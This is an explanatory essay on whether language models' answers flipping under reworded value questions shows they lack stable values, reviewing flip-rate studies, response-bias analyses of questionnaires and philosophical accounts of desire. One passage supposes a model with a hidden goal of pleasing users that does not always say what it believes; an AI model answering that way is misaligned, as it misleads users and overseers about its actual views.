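# Whether framing instability shows that language models lack stable values

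## The argument from unstable answers to missing values

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. People ask these models questions about values, such as whether to report a colleague or how much tax the rich should pay, and researchers give them questionnaires to find out which values they have. The answers often depend on the wording. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) presented GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model then in wide use, with the proposition that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral". The model agreed when asked for its "thoughts" on the proposition but disagreed when asked for its "view".

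Newer models also reverse their answers when the wording changes. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a story about a repairman who cannot pay for his daughter's surgery and has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The eight US commercial models agreed that he should rob the store in 40% of runs, and disagreed that he should not rob it in 98%. Disagreeing with "he should not" is weaker than recommending robbery. Human coders who read a sample of responses from the whole experiment found that 39 of 102 apparent endorsements were not endorsements, so the true swing is probably smaller. Random output does not explain the swing, because the sensitivity to wording did not shrink when Elkins and Chun re-ran seven of the models with the randomness switched off.

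Four different processes could make language models reverse their answers when a question is reframed, and only one of them supports the conclusion that the models have no stable values.

### What counts as framing

A value is a standing tendency to favour some outcomes or actions over others, and it should explain many separate choices. Someone who values honesty, for example, will hand back extra change and also own up to a mistake at work. A stable value stays the same across changes of wording, format and occasion that give no reason to choose differently. Framing changes how a question is put but leaves the facts and the options the same. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) gives a standard example from human research, in which people rate a medical treatment higher when they read that 85% of patients survive than when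 they read that 15% die.

Framing instability occurs when a change in framing alone changes a model's answer to a value question. Researchers usually measure it by the flip rate, the share of question pairs differing only in framing that receive opposite answers. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an average flip rate of 28.6%. Many of the studies use forced-choice questions, which require the model to pick one of the options offered.

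A change that gives a moral reason to answer differently does not count as framing, because a model with stable values ought to respond to it. If the questioner adds that a charity has already paid for the daughter's surgery, a new answer shows only that the model took in the new fact. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), which borrows its tests from economists' surveys of what people would pay for things, requires answers both to respond to what should matter and to ignore what should not. Models can fail either requirement. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) improved outcomes step by step and offered each version against the same alternative. In 59% of these series, GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off chose a better version less often than a worse one at least once.

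It is sometimes hard to tell a framing from a reason. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and had four models judge several versions of each post. Small edits, such as a change in the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, while retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%. The retellings kept the conflict intact, but a neutral third-person report is not quite the same evidence as a plea from one of the parties, and a careful human judge might treat them differently too. McKenzie and colleagues make the general point that even logically equivalent descriptions can carry different information, because speakers do not choose them at random.

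Small flip rates should also be compared with a baseline. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva reran the original posts unchanged, the models gave different answers on 4 to 13% of them, so the 7.5% flip rate for small edits may include hardly any framing effect. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), rewording clinical cases flipped fewer than 9% of three frontier models' decisions, compared with 3% for rerunning the same cases, which leaves a modest gap.

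### The argument and what it assumes

The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. If a model had a stable value that settles a question, it would give the same answer under every framing of that question.
2. The model gives different answers under different framings.
3. So the model has no stable value that settles the question.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 2 is true of many models and many questions, even after allowing for answers that would change if the same question were repeated. By definition, framing does not change a stable value, but it could still change the answer by affecting something between the value and the answer. Premise 1 is about answers, so it is not true by definition, and ruling out this possibility requires three assumptions.

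One assumption behind the argument is that the question measures the value. A model that favours the second of two options, whatever they are, will reverse its moral choice when a researcher swaps their order, but the reversal is not evidence about its moral values. Repeating the question does not help, because the model will pick the second option every time. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) takes from psychology the distinction between reliability, which is consistency across repeated measurement, and validity, which is whether an instrument measures what it claims to measure. The model's answers are perfectly reliable in this sense, but they are not a valid measure of its moral values.

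Premise 1 also assumes that the same respondent answers each time. This is obvious when the respondent is a person, but a language model has learned from the text of many writers and can continue a sermon as readily as a student's blog. If the wording of a question affects which sort of writer the model imitates, two wordings may draw answers from two respondents who disagree with each other, even though each is consistent.

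Finally, the argument assumes that a model's values determine its answers without noise. Suppose a model favours one answer to every question and gives it under 80% of framings, with the wording acting as a random disturbance. Its flip rate, the probability that two randomly chosen framings produce opposite answers, is then 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. A model that has fixed answers to 36% of the questions and in effect tosses a coin on the other 64% has the same flip rate. The flip rate alone therefore cannot distinguish a model with a preference on every question from one with no preference on most of them.

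Premise 1 is also limited by the words "that settles a question". McKenzie and colleagues point out that preferences are often incomplete. A person may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no exact figure in mind, and so could buy it for $15 on Monday but refuse it at that price on Tuesday without any change in what they value. Unstable answers to a close moral dilemma may be similar, which makes them weaker evidence of missing values than unstable answers to a question that the supposed value should decide easily.

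### Four accounts of the instability

The measurement account rejects the assumption that the question measures the value, and attributes the instability to questionnaires and answer formats that do not measure a model's values. On this view, the model may or may not have stable values, and its answers are a poor guide either way.

The hidden-preference account drops the assumption that a model's answers express its preferences without noise. On this account, a model has stable preferences, but researchers have to infer them from many answers together. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) took this approach. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), they collected choices between pairs drawn from about 500 outcomes, fitted a numerical score to each outcome, and treated the remaining inconsistencies as random variation. After testing 106 models, Zhang, Chen and colleagues take a related view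 in *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), describing answers that swing from one query to the next around a stable centre.

On the persona account, it is wrong to assume that a single respondent gives all the answers. A model can play many characters, or personas, each with its own traits and values, and the prompt affects which one answers. The Assistant is the default persona that a chat model acquires in its later training. Each persona may be entirely consistent, in which case the mistake is to average across them.

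If all three assumptions hold, the no-values account follows, on which the model has no stable values underlying its answers and constructs each answer anew. A better questionnaire, a fixed persona or a larger sample would not uncover a value. *Randomness, Not Representation*, by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, made a similar argument in 2025 against Mazeika and colleagues' claim that models have stable preferences.

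One account need not fit every model or every question. A model might have a firm preference about cruelty, no view on tariffs, and a tendency to choose "agree" that distorts its answers on both.

### Two studies that pointed in opposite directions

Two studies from 2024 set the terms of the debate. Both tested models that are now old, so their numbers are out of date, but how the studies differed is still instructive.

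Röttger and colleagues used the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. They found 12 earlier papers that had given the test to language models, 10 of which used prompts meant to make the model pick an option. Röttger and colleagues first tested ten models without that instruction. Four never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant, a version of Mistral 7B, gave one 75.8% of the time. In 95 of 100 invalid responses that the researchers read closely, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion.

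Then they pressed the models to choose, with prompts as strong as "or I will lose my job and my grandmother will die". The GPT-4 models still rarely chose an answer. Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 did, so the team asked both for their opinions in ten nearly identical wordings. Mistral contradicted itself on 14 of the 62 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23. The settings made each model's output deterministic, so the contradictions came from the wording, not chance. On the test's map of political positions, the gap between a model's two most distant results was larger than that between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

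In the last experiment the models wrote free text, such as a blog post that took a clear stance. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in free text. No proposition showed the reverse pattern. Random noise would have changed answers in both directions, so this suggests a response bias, a tendency to favour one end of a scale whatever the question. Either the multiple-choice format made the models more likely to agree or the free-text format made them more likely to disagree. This is good evidence for the measurement account, though it doesn't explain the contradictions within a single format.

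The same results also limit what the argument can prove. GPT-3.5 did not contradict itself on 39 propositions, and Mistral did not on 48. Both stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the map under every wording. Röttger and colleagues concluded that the models lay between a single stable persona and an open-ended mixture of characters, and advised researchers to limit their claims to the setting they had tested.

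Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, expected to find inconsistency but mostly did not. They had GPT-4 generate more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics and checked the questions. They then compared a model's answers across paraphrases, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and four languages. They measured inconsistency as the average distance between the model's answer probabilities under each version and a central distribution, where zero means no change and about 0.46 means a complete reversal on a two-way question. Across related questions on a topic, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 averaged 0.19, and human participants averaged 0.29. The model scored around 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia, and people's consistency varied across topics in much the same way.

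The comparison with people is somewhat biased in the models' favor, because Moore and colleagues had probabilities for the models but only definite answers from the participants. A model that moves from 60% support to 40% has changed its preferred answer, but this counts as only a small fraction of the maximum distance, whereas a person's change of answer counts as the full distance.

This difference in scoring also explains part of the disagreement between the two studies, whose results can both be right. Röttger and colleagues counted a proposition as unstable if any of ten wordings produced a contradiction, while Moore and colleagues used an average distance. The consistent models in the later study also had at least 34 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for Mistral in the earlier one. Moore and colleagues also included uncontroversial topics, such as Thanksgiving, on which models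 were more consistent.

Moore and colleagues assume that consistency is necessary for having a value, which is a milder form of premise 1. They do not treat it as sufficient, and one of their findings shows why. Base models, which have not had the later training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, were generally more consistent than the chat models made from them, and their consistency was about the same on every topic. A base model that gave roughly even odds to the possible answers to every question would score very well on this measure without favouring any of them.

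### From random output to a missing mechanism

Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, drew the strongest conclusion of the three. They tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on a 40-item questionnaire about personal values, with a six-point scale, and on 1,613 scenarios that each offer two actions. They asked every question ten times, had a second copy of each model argue against the first copy's choice for nine rounds, and collected free-text opinions. They defined "flip rate" as the share of questions on which the answer changed at least once in ten repeats of the same prompt, which differs from the usual definition. On the questionnaire, it ranged from 0% for Mistral-7B to 100% for GLM4-9B. The models' reported confidence was only weakly related to how consistent their answers were. Du and colleagues took the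 randomness to suggest that current models "lack a reliable internal mechanism for stable value reasoning".

The step from unstable answers to missing values does not follow from these data. Given the same prompt, a language model computes essentially the same probabilities for its next word every time, and the software then draws from them, so variation across ten identical prompts comes from the draw. This variation shows how widely the model spreads its probabilities. The spread may reflect a near tie between neighbouring points on the scale, since a 5 on one run followed by a 6 on the next counts as a flip. GLM4-9B was unstable on every item of the questionnaire but never changed its choice of action in ten repeats of the original scenarios, which would be hard to explain if it simply lacked the mechanism for stable values. Du and colleagues themselves suspected that the number of answer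 options caused the instability.

The order of the options, rather than the model's values, explains some of the other instability. Llama-3-8B tended to choose the second option in the scenarios, and when the researchers swapped the two options, it chose the same value only 33% of the time.

Repeating the same answer is no better as evidence that a mechanism exists. Mistral-7B answered each questionnaire item the same way all ten times, but kept that answer only about a fifth of the time after minor changes to the prompts.

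## What it takes to have a value

Whether unstable answers are evidence that a model lacks a value depends on what having a value involves. Philosophers have debated this mainly for beliefs and desires, but a value is similar enough to a standing desire that the same standards apply. They disagree about whether a desire is a pattern in behaviour, an internal cause of behaviour or a bundle of tendencies. The same flip rate is stronger evidence against a model having a value on some of these views than on others.

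### Values as explanations of behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system has a desire if and only if attributing that desire to it explains its behaviour well. The system doesn't need any particular internal structure. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) gives three criteria for a good explanation: accuracy (its predictions are correct), power (it makes correct predictions in many independently specifiable circumstances) and tractability (its predictions are easy to derive). Whether an explanation is good enough depends partly on its rivals.

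A friend's desire for coffee meets all three criteria. It explains why she buys a cup, and it predicts that she will not want another after drinking several but may want one tomorrow. An apple's supposed desire to fall does not meet them, because we can tell when the apple "wants" to fall only by watching it fall.

Lederman and Mahowald do not commit themselves to interpretationism, but they think interpretationists can make a case that language models have beliefs and desires. If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks for a list of Lu's features, it might answer that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. Saying that the model believes Lu is a French history professor explains this answer and lets us quickly predict others. A full account of the model's weights would also explain the answer, but nobody could use it to make quick predictions.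 Some inconsistency would not rule out the belief, just as slips of the tongue do not show that people lack beliefs. But if the model gave radically inconsistent answers to further questions about Lu, the supposed belief would no longer explain anything. If it did so on every subject, interpretationists would deny that it had any beliefs.

On this view, how much instability undermines a value is a matter of degree. If a model chooses the honest option under 90% of framings, "it values honesty" is a good explanation with some errors. If it chooses the honest option mainly when that option comes second, "it tends to pick the second option" predicts more of its answers, is just as easy to use and also covers questions unrelated to honesty, so interpretationists would no longer attribute that value to the model. In less clear cases, a defender of the honesty explanation can add exceptions, such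 as "it values honesty unless the question mentions money". Each exception makes the explanation more accurate but harder to use, and interpretationists have no exact rule for when to stop adding them.

### Values as internal causes

Representationalists require an internal state that represents something and plays the right causal role, which for a desire means steering the system's choices towards whatever the state represents. A program that looked up every reply in an enormous table could behave exactly as if it valued honesty and still fail this standard, because no common internal state would be producing its choices.

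Researchers can test for such states. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains the method with an example from grammar. Researchers first train a probe, a simple program that reads a network's internal activations, to tell whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. They then erase that information from the activations and check whether the model starts to get its verbs wrong. When the model makes a mistake without this intervention, they can also check whether the probe reads the wrong grammatical number, and whether correcting the activations corrects the verb.

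A value would be harder to find in this way. A model that doesn't value honesty could still have an internal state that registers which option is more honest. To be a value, that state would also have to push the model's choices towards the honest option in many different situations. One candidate for a state that influences choices is a preference vector, a direction in the activations that predicts which option a model chooses. Altering this direction changes the choice.

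To a representationalist, having a value means having a certain internal state, so behaviour alone cannot settle whether a model has stable values. When rewording a question changes the model's answer, the state may have stayed the same while something else overrode it, the state may have changed with the wording, or there may have been no such state. The model has a stable value only in the first case.

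In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein assessed language models against the main philosophical theories of representation and concluded that the models represent the world. One of their examples is a small model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A probe could read the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein were less sure that language models have the stable dispositions to act that desires also require. They cite coding agents as evidence for such dispositions, because these agents break a goal into parts, write and test code, and revise their plans when something fails. But users set the agents' goals, and training may leave competing tendencies with no clear order of priority. They expect representationalists to get an answer sooner than interpretationists,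 because researchers can inspect everything inside a model.

The Othello model also shows how a model could meet one standard but not the other. Millière and Buckner report later work which found that it relies on many local and sometimes conflicting rules rather than one consistent procedure. A model's reliable honesty might also come from a collection of such rules. An interpretationist could still say that the model values honesty, but a representationalist who requires a single state behind the choices could not.

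Some philosophers require more than a causal role. According to Millière and Buckner, Patrick Butlin holds that a system has desires only if it uses its goals in practical reasoning and has acquired a coherent set of goals through learning. He thinks most agents built on language models fall short because designers specify their goals. If desires require coherent goals, conflicting answers are stronger evidence that a model lacks desires, provided that the answers reflect conflicting goals.

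### Values as patterns of tendencies

Dispositionalists hold that having an attitude means being disposed to behave in certain ways. Someone who values honesty tends to tell the truth when a lie would be easier and to object when colleagues mislead a customer. Eric Schwitzgebel, who defends a dispositional account of belief, argues that people often have only some of the relevant dispositions and are then in between believing and not believing. Values can work the same way. A man might repay every debt and never cheat a customer, yet routinely lie to his wife about money. On this view, once we have described all his tendencies, there is no further fact about whether he really values honesty.

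GLM4-9B's choices in Du and colleagues' scenarios held steady, while its questionnaire answers did not. A dispositionalist can accept both results: the model has a steady tendency to choose certain actions in those scenarios, but no steady tendency to rate itself in a particular way. Instability shows which parts of the pattern of dispositions are missing, but only a great deal of instability would show that the whole pattern is missing.

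The claim that a model "partly values honesty" fits almost any set of answers. To make it informative, researchers would have to list the tendencies that make up the value before testing, and then report how many of them the model has.

### The sceptic's case and a reply

Sceptics can argue that language models are too unstable to meet any of these standards. If a slight change of wording makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. Goldstein and Levinstein, who credit this point to Murray Shanahan and others, call instability "potentially the most serious threat" to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires.

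Goldstein's argument in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* does not depend on test results. He argues that any system that makes choices by predicting the next word must have intransitive preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. A trader could take such a system through these swaps repeatedly, charging a small fee each time. This limits how coherent a language model's preferences can be, but people also fall short of ideal rationality, and we don't conclude that they have no preferences.

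Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reject the sceptic's case entirely and argue that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent. They start by observing that it answers questions. Answering is an action, actions require intentions, and intentions involve goals, so a system that answers questions has goals. They think failures are poor evidence against this, and call the inference from bad performance to missing mental capacities the "performance–existence fallacy". Nobody doubts that eight-year-olds have beliefs, even though they contradict themselves, make things up and walk off mid-conversation.

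Cappelen and Dever also discuss sensitivity to wording. In a well-known puzzle, a farmer has to take a fox, a chicken and a bag of grain across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. When they changed the puzzle so that everything fitted in the boat at once, ChatGPT still gave the solution with several crossings. A sceptic would conclude that ChatGPT had never reasoned about the puzzle and was only matching a familiar pattern. Cappelen and Dever reply that people also fail badly in the wrong circumstances, and that a tester can make anyone's success rate high or low by choosing the tasks. The sceptic therefore needs to explain why these tasks are the ones that matter.

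This is a good reply to anyone who infers from occasional failures that a capacity is missing. It works less well when a rival explanation predicts the particular mistake, as pattern-matching does for the farmer puzzle. Even if the argument succeeds, the goals it establishes are too minimal to settle questions about values. A model might say in one conversation that the repairman should rob the store and in another that he should not. It has answered the question both times, so it may well have the goal of answering, but that doesn't show whether it has a stable view of robbery.

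*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) takes a more cautious position. It treats our ordinary habit of attributing beliefs and desires to language models as a reason to think they have them, though one that other evidence can overturn. Framing instability could be evidence of that kind against a particular value without counting against the other beliefs and desires we attribute to a model.

### Competence and performance

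Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. Millière and Buckner point out that a model can perform well without the competence or badly despite having it. It may pass a test because the answers were in its training data, and then fail a trivial variation. It may also fail a test that makes demands unrelated to the capacity. If we treat a value as the competence and an answer as the performance, a model could have a value and still answer inconsistently because it has trouble with, say, a six-point scale.

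The measurement account and the hidden-preference account both rely on this distinction, and defenders of either can misuse it. If they attribute every flip to interference and every consistent answer to the value, no result could be evidence that the model lacks the value. Saying that the model has the value would then explain its answers no better than saying that an apple wants to fall explains why it falls.

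The claim that interference hides a model's competence is testable if its defender names the source of interference in advance and predicts what will happen without it. For example, if the order of the options hides a preference for honesty, averaging over both orders should reveal that preference, and the model should also favor honesty on new questions. If it does not, the defender can blame another source of interference, but each new excuse should make us more doubtful.

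Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model may have one stable but hidden goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its answers vary because it does not always say what it believes. If the simplest version of this were true, the model would agree with whatever statement the user puts to it. Elkins and Chun's results count against that version, because in most runs the US commercial models did not agree with the statement that the repairman should rob the store, or with the statement that he should not. A subtler version is that the model responds to hints in the wording about what the user wants to hear. This could still be true, but testing it requires working out what each wording hints at without looking at the model's answers.

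### Missing, unstable and narrow values

People who say that a model "lacks stable values" may mean that it has no value on some matter, that its value changes, or that it has a stable value that applies to fewer situations than they expected. These claims predict different results if, for example, a researcher asks 100 questions in which honesty conflicts with convenience, 50 about lying to friends and 50 about bluffing in business negotiations, and puts each question in two wordings.

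| What is true of the model | Flip rate, friends | Flip rate, negotiations | Does one answer help to predict others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has no value concerning honesty and chooses at random | About 50% | About 50% | No |
| It favours honesty under one wording and convenience under the other | Near 100% | Near 100% | Yes, within each wording |
| It always favours honesty with friends and chooses at random in negotiations | 0% | About 50% | Yes, among the questions about friends |

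The model with no value has a lower flip rate than the model whose value changes. Researchers therefore need to check whether answers to different questions are consistent with each other, as well as how often they flip. They also need to vary the order and labels of the options. Otherwise, a model that always picked the first option would look like the model whose value changes if the honest option came first in one wording and last in the other.

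Real results often look more like the third pattern. Llama 3, for example, answered consistently on women's rights but not on euthanasia. This is compatible with a stable value of limited scope, though consistency alone does not prove that the model has one.

A value can have a narrow scope. Many people who would never lie to a friend, for example, are happy to bluff at poker. But it must be possible to describe the scope without looking at the answers the value is supposed to explain, and the scope must include many separate choices. A tendency to agree with one exact sentence about free markets explains only one answer, so it does not count as a value.

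### What the values would belong to

A company can train one network and run it in many conversations at once, and the network can take on different personas in them. Values might belong to the trained network, to a single conversation or to a persona. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares these candidates as possible locations for a mind. It also considers the hardware, but one conversation can move between data centres and one chip can serve many conversations, so hardware is a poor match for anything that users talk to.

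The network behaves so differently in different conversations that no coherent set of desires predicts what it will do. This is one reason why David Chalmers argues, in his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, that users interact with "quasi-agents" tied to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than with the network. He uses "quasi" to leave open whether a model's desires are real. A system has a quasi-desire if we can interpret its behaviour as expressing a desire.

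Beckmann and Butlin argue that the steps of a conversation are linked in a way that makes the conversation a candidate for having a mind. A model stores intermediate results for each word and uses them when it produces later words. In one experiment by other researchers, Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", and an internal feature for "rabbit" became active before it had written the first word of the line. The stored results carried this feature forward and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme, much as an intention would.

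Jonathan Birch denies that a chatbot's character has a lasting mind. As Keeling and Street (2026) describe his view, several models may help produce one character in a single conversation, so the character is not a continuous entity with a mind and exists only as a projection by the user. Beckmann and Butlin reply that Birch overlooks the results a model stores during the conversation, which connect its steps far more richly than the transcript does. But they concede that if a different model takes over midway, it has to build its own stored results from the transcript, and they count this as a second mind.

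The character a model plays can also change during a conversation, even though the model stays the same. Beckmann and Butlin studied a conversation in which the open-weight model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into a persona that claims to be conscious. They altered the stored results from the model's own earlier turns, moving them towards the Assistant, and left the text of the conversation as it was. When asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the alteration and a "language model" every time with it. On 12 further questions, some of them about morality and safety, its average resemblance to the conscious persona fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9. This was a small test of one model, but the network and the text were the same in both conditions, so the difference in answers came from the stored trace of the persona.

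One of these candidates can be unstable while another is stable. If a model gives opposite answers in two fresh conversations, the network has no single stable value that settles the question, but each conversation may still have stable values of its own. A reversal within one conversation is evidence that the conversation lacks a stable value, but it is evidence against a persona having one only if the same persona gave both answers. Flip rates from experiments that start a new conversation for every question are therefore mainly evidence about the network.

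Goldstein and Levinstein consider the idea that each session with a model produces a separate agent, so that one agent wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. If we extended this idea and gave every question its own agent, no agent would be inconsistent, but none would have a value either, because one answer cannot reveal a tendency that explains many choices. To defend a persona's values against evidence that the model's answers change with framing, researchers need a way to tell which persona is answering without relying on the answers themselves. They could, for example, measure the model's internal activations, as Beckmann and Butlin did.

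## Instruments that record the form of the question

The measurement account attributes framing instability to the form of a question, such as the order of the options, their labels, and whether agreeing indicates more or less of a trait. There is now strong evidence that form influences models' answers. It is less clear what remains once researchers remove that influence, and the results so far look better for moral dilemmas than for personality questionnaires.

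### Separating a trait from a response bias

Some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire says. Psychologists detect this with reverse-keyed items, on which agreement indicates less of the trait being measured. For neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset, "I worry about things" is a forward-keyed item and "I keep my cool" is a reverse-keyed one. A neurotic person should agree with the first statement and disagree with the second. Someone who agrees with both is probably showing a response bias.

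Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this idea to language models. They described each answer with an equation:

x = m + k(t − m) + b + e

Here x is the answer, m is the midpoint of the scale, t is the respondent's trait, b is its response bias and e is random noise. The value of k is 1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed items. A high trait therefore raises answers to forward-keyed items and lowers answers to reverse-keyed ones, while a positive bias raises both.

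Let F be the average answer to the forward-keyed items and R the average answer to the reverse-keyed items. With enough items for the noise to average out, F = t + b and R = 2m − t + b. Solving for the trait and the bias gives:

t = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

If a model averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed items and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed items of a five-point scale, whose midpoint is 3, its trait score is 3 + (4.2 − 3.4)/2 = 3.4 and its bias is (4.2 + 3.4)/2 − 3 = 0.8. The model is slightly above the midpoint on the trait and strongly favours high numbers. A researcher who used only the forward-keyed items would give it a trait score of 4.2. One who used only the reverse-keyed items would flip the scale before scoring, as psychologists normally do, and get 6 − 3.4 = 2.6. The two researchers would disagree about whether the same model was high or low on the trait.

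### Bias in 56 models

Meyer and colleagues tested 56 chat models. Ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, and the other 46 were open-weight, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models completed 29 instruments, each a scale or task that measures a single trait. Five came from a 300-item personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had answered. The other 24 came from a set of questionnaires and gambling tasks about risk that 1,507 people had completed. In the gambling tasks, the equivalent of reverse keying is to list the risky gamble as option A in some problems and as option B in others. The researchers asked each question in a new conversation and switched off random sampling.

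They then looked at the correlation between F and R across respondents. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high F will have a low R, and the correlation will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, it will be positive. More exactly, if the trait and the bias are independent and have variances V(t) and V(b), the correlation is

ρ = (V(b) − V(t)) / (V(b) + V(t))

and the share of the variance that comes from bias is V(b)/(V(b) + V(t)), which equals (1 + ρ)/2.

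For the five personality traits, ρ ranged from −0.82 to −0.69 in people and from 0.61 to 0.81 in models. Bias therefore accounted for 9–16% of the variance between people and 81–90% of the variance between models.

Some obvious explanations for this failed. Five models had answered every personality item with the same number, but all five correlations stayed positive when those models were excluded. Language models sometimes mishandle negation, which is common in reverse-keyed items, but leaving out the negated items made almost no difference. Eagerness to agree with the user would push all the models in one direction, but some leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. Larger open-weight models were not significantly less biased than smaller ones. The proprietary models did better, with a typical bias that matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness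 but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

Meyer and colleagues also examined consistency within each test. To check that a scale measures one thing, psychologists usually flip the scores on reverse-keyed items and see whether respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others. In models, this apparent consistency depended almost entirely on how balanced the test's keying was. Across the 29 instruments, the correlation between consistency and the proportion of reverse-keyed items was −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between two items was 0.61, and the usual reliability coefficient was between 0.85 and 0.96, which most psychologists would consider good or excellent. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero. The pattern held across ten ways of asking the questions,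 including one that reversed the answer scale.

High reliability on an unbalanced questionnaire, where agreement always counts the same way, is weak evidence of a real trait, because a model that always leans towards "agree" will also look extremely reliable. This weakens the conclusions of earlier studies that relied on such evidence.

### What a high bias share leaves open

The bias shares describe differences between models, not how stable any one model's traits are. Suppose several companies train their assistants to be almost equally agreeable, so that the variance of the trait is 0.01, while the variance of the bias is 0.09. The bias share is then 0.09/0.10, or 90%, even if every assistant's agreeableness is perfectly stable. Similarly, if a dozen people of nearly the same height wore shoes with different heels, the heels would explain most of the differences in their measured height,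 but this would not show that the people lacked stable heights.

The correlation of −0.95 does not show that the assistants' traits are unstable either, because nearly identical traits would also produce a similar pattern. In Meyer and colleagues' equation, the average covariance between two items, after flipping the reverse-keyed ones, is roughly V(t) + (1 − 2q)²V(b), where q is the proportion of reverse-keyed items. With the variances in the example, the average covariance is 0.10 on a test with no reverse-keyed items and 0.01 on a balanced test. The assistants' consistency would fall sharply on balanced tests because they hardly differ in agreeableness, however stable each one was.

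Third, Meyer and colleagues found that the models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint of the scale on all five traits. This finding is more damaging to the idea that the models share strong, stable traits, because if they were all very agreeable, for example, their agreeableness estimates would cluster near the top.

This evidence is weakened by the fact that a large bias can force the trait estimate towards the midpoint. A model that answers 5 to everything gets a trait estimate of 3 and a bias of 2, whatever its actual trait. On a five-point scale, the size of the bias and the distance between the trait estimate and the midpoint cannot add up to more than 2, so a model with a bias of 1.5 must have a trait estimate between 2.5 and 3.5. We therefore learn very little from an estimate near 3 for the most biased models. Such an estimate is more informative for models with little bias.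 Even then, some of the items, such as "I like to go to parties", hardly apply to a chatbot, and a middling score on them may not mean much.

Meyer and colleagues leave open whether the problem lies with the instruments or the models, and warn against concluding too early that language models have no dispositions. Their tests covered only personality and risk. A model could have no settled attitude to parties or gambling and still have a firm view on whether to break a promise.

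### Moral stances behind yes and no

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran a similar analysis on moral questions. Huang used 20 dilemmas, each a choice between breaking a moral rule for the greater good and following the rule. Huang tested ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, some at several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million trials.

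When a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve?", it endorses the action, but it also picks the word "yes" and perhaps the option printed first. Huang varied these separately. Changing "approve" to "oppose" separates the moral stance from the word, because a model that approves should now say "no". Printing "no" before "yes" tests whether the order affects the answer. Huang also replaced the words with the labels A and B, with A meaning "yes" in some questions and "no" in others. This could reveal a preference for the affirmative answer regardless of its label or position.

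Word and position sometimes had very large effects. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the option printed last, but almost no preference for either verdict. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, was little affected by the word but had a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. This second result deserves less weight because, when Huang reversed the whole question instead of only the verb, the pull shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13 and was no longer clearly different from zero.

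To compare these yes-or-no answers with another format, Huang had the models rate on numerical scales how acceptable each course of action was, using 24 versions of the rating question. A model's stance on a dilemma is the difference between its ratings of the two courses, and runs from −1 (entirely in favour of following the rule) to 1 (entirely in favour of breaking it). Across the versions, a model's stance on a dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21, far less than the largest effects in the yes-or-no questions. The models and stories were the same, so the answer format must explain much of the difference.

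### How a fixed stance can produce opposite answers

Huang's equation for the yes-or-no answers shows how this can happen. The probability that a model endorses breaking the rule is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = (a + f)/w in one frame and z = (a − f)/w in the other

The model's stance is *a*, and its susceptibility to framing, *f*, measures how far the frame pushes it in either direction. Huang calls *w* decisiveness, though a smaller *w* means a more decisive model, one that switches abruptly from rejecting a course of action to endorsing it as its stance crosses the balance point.

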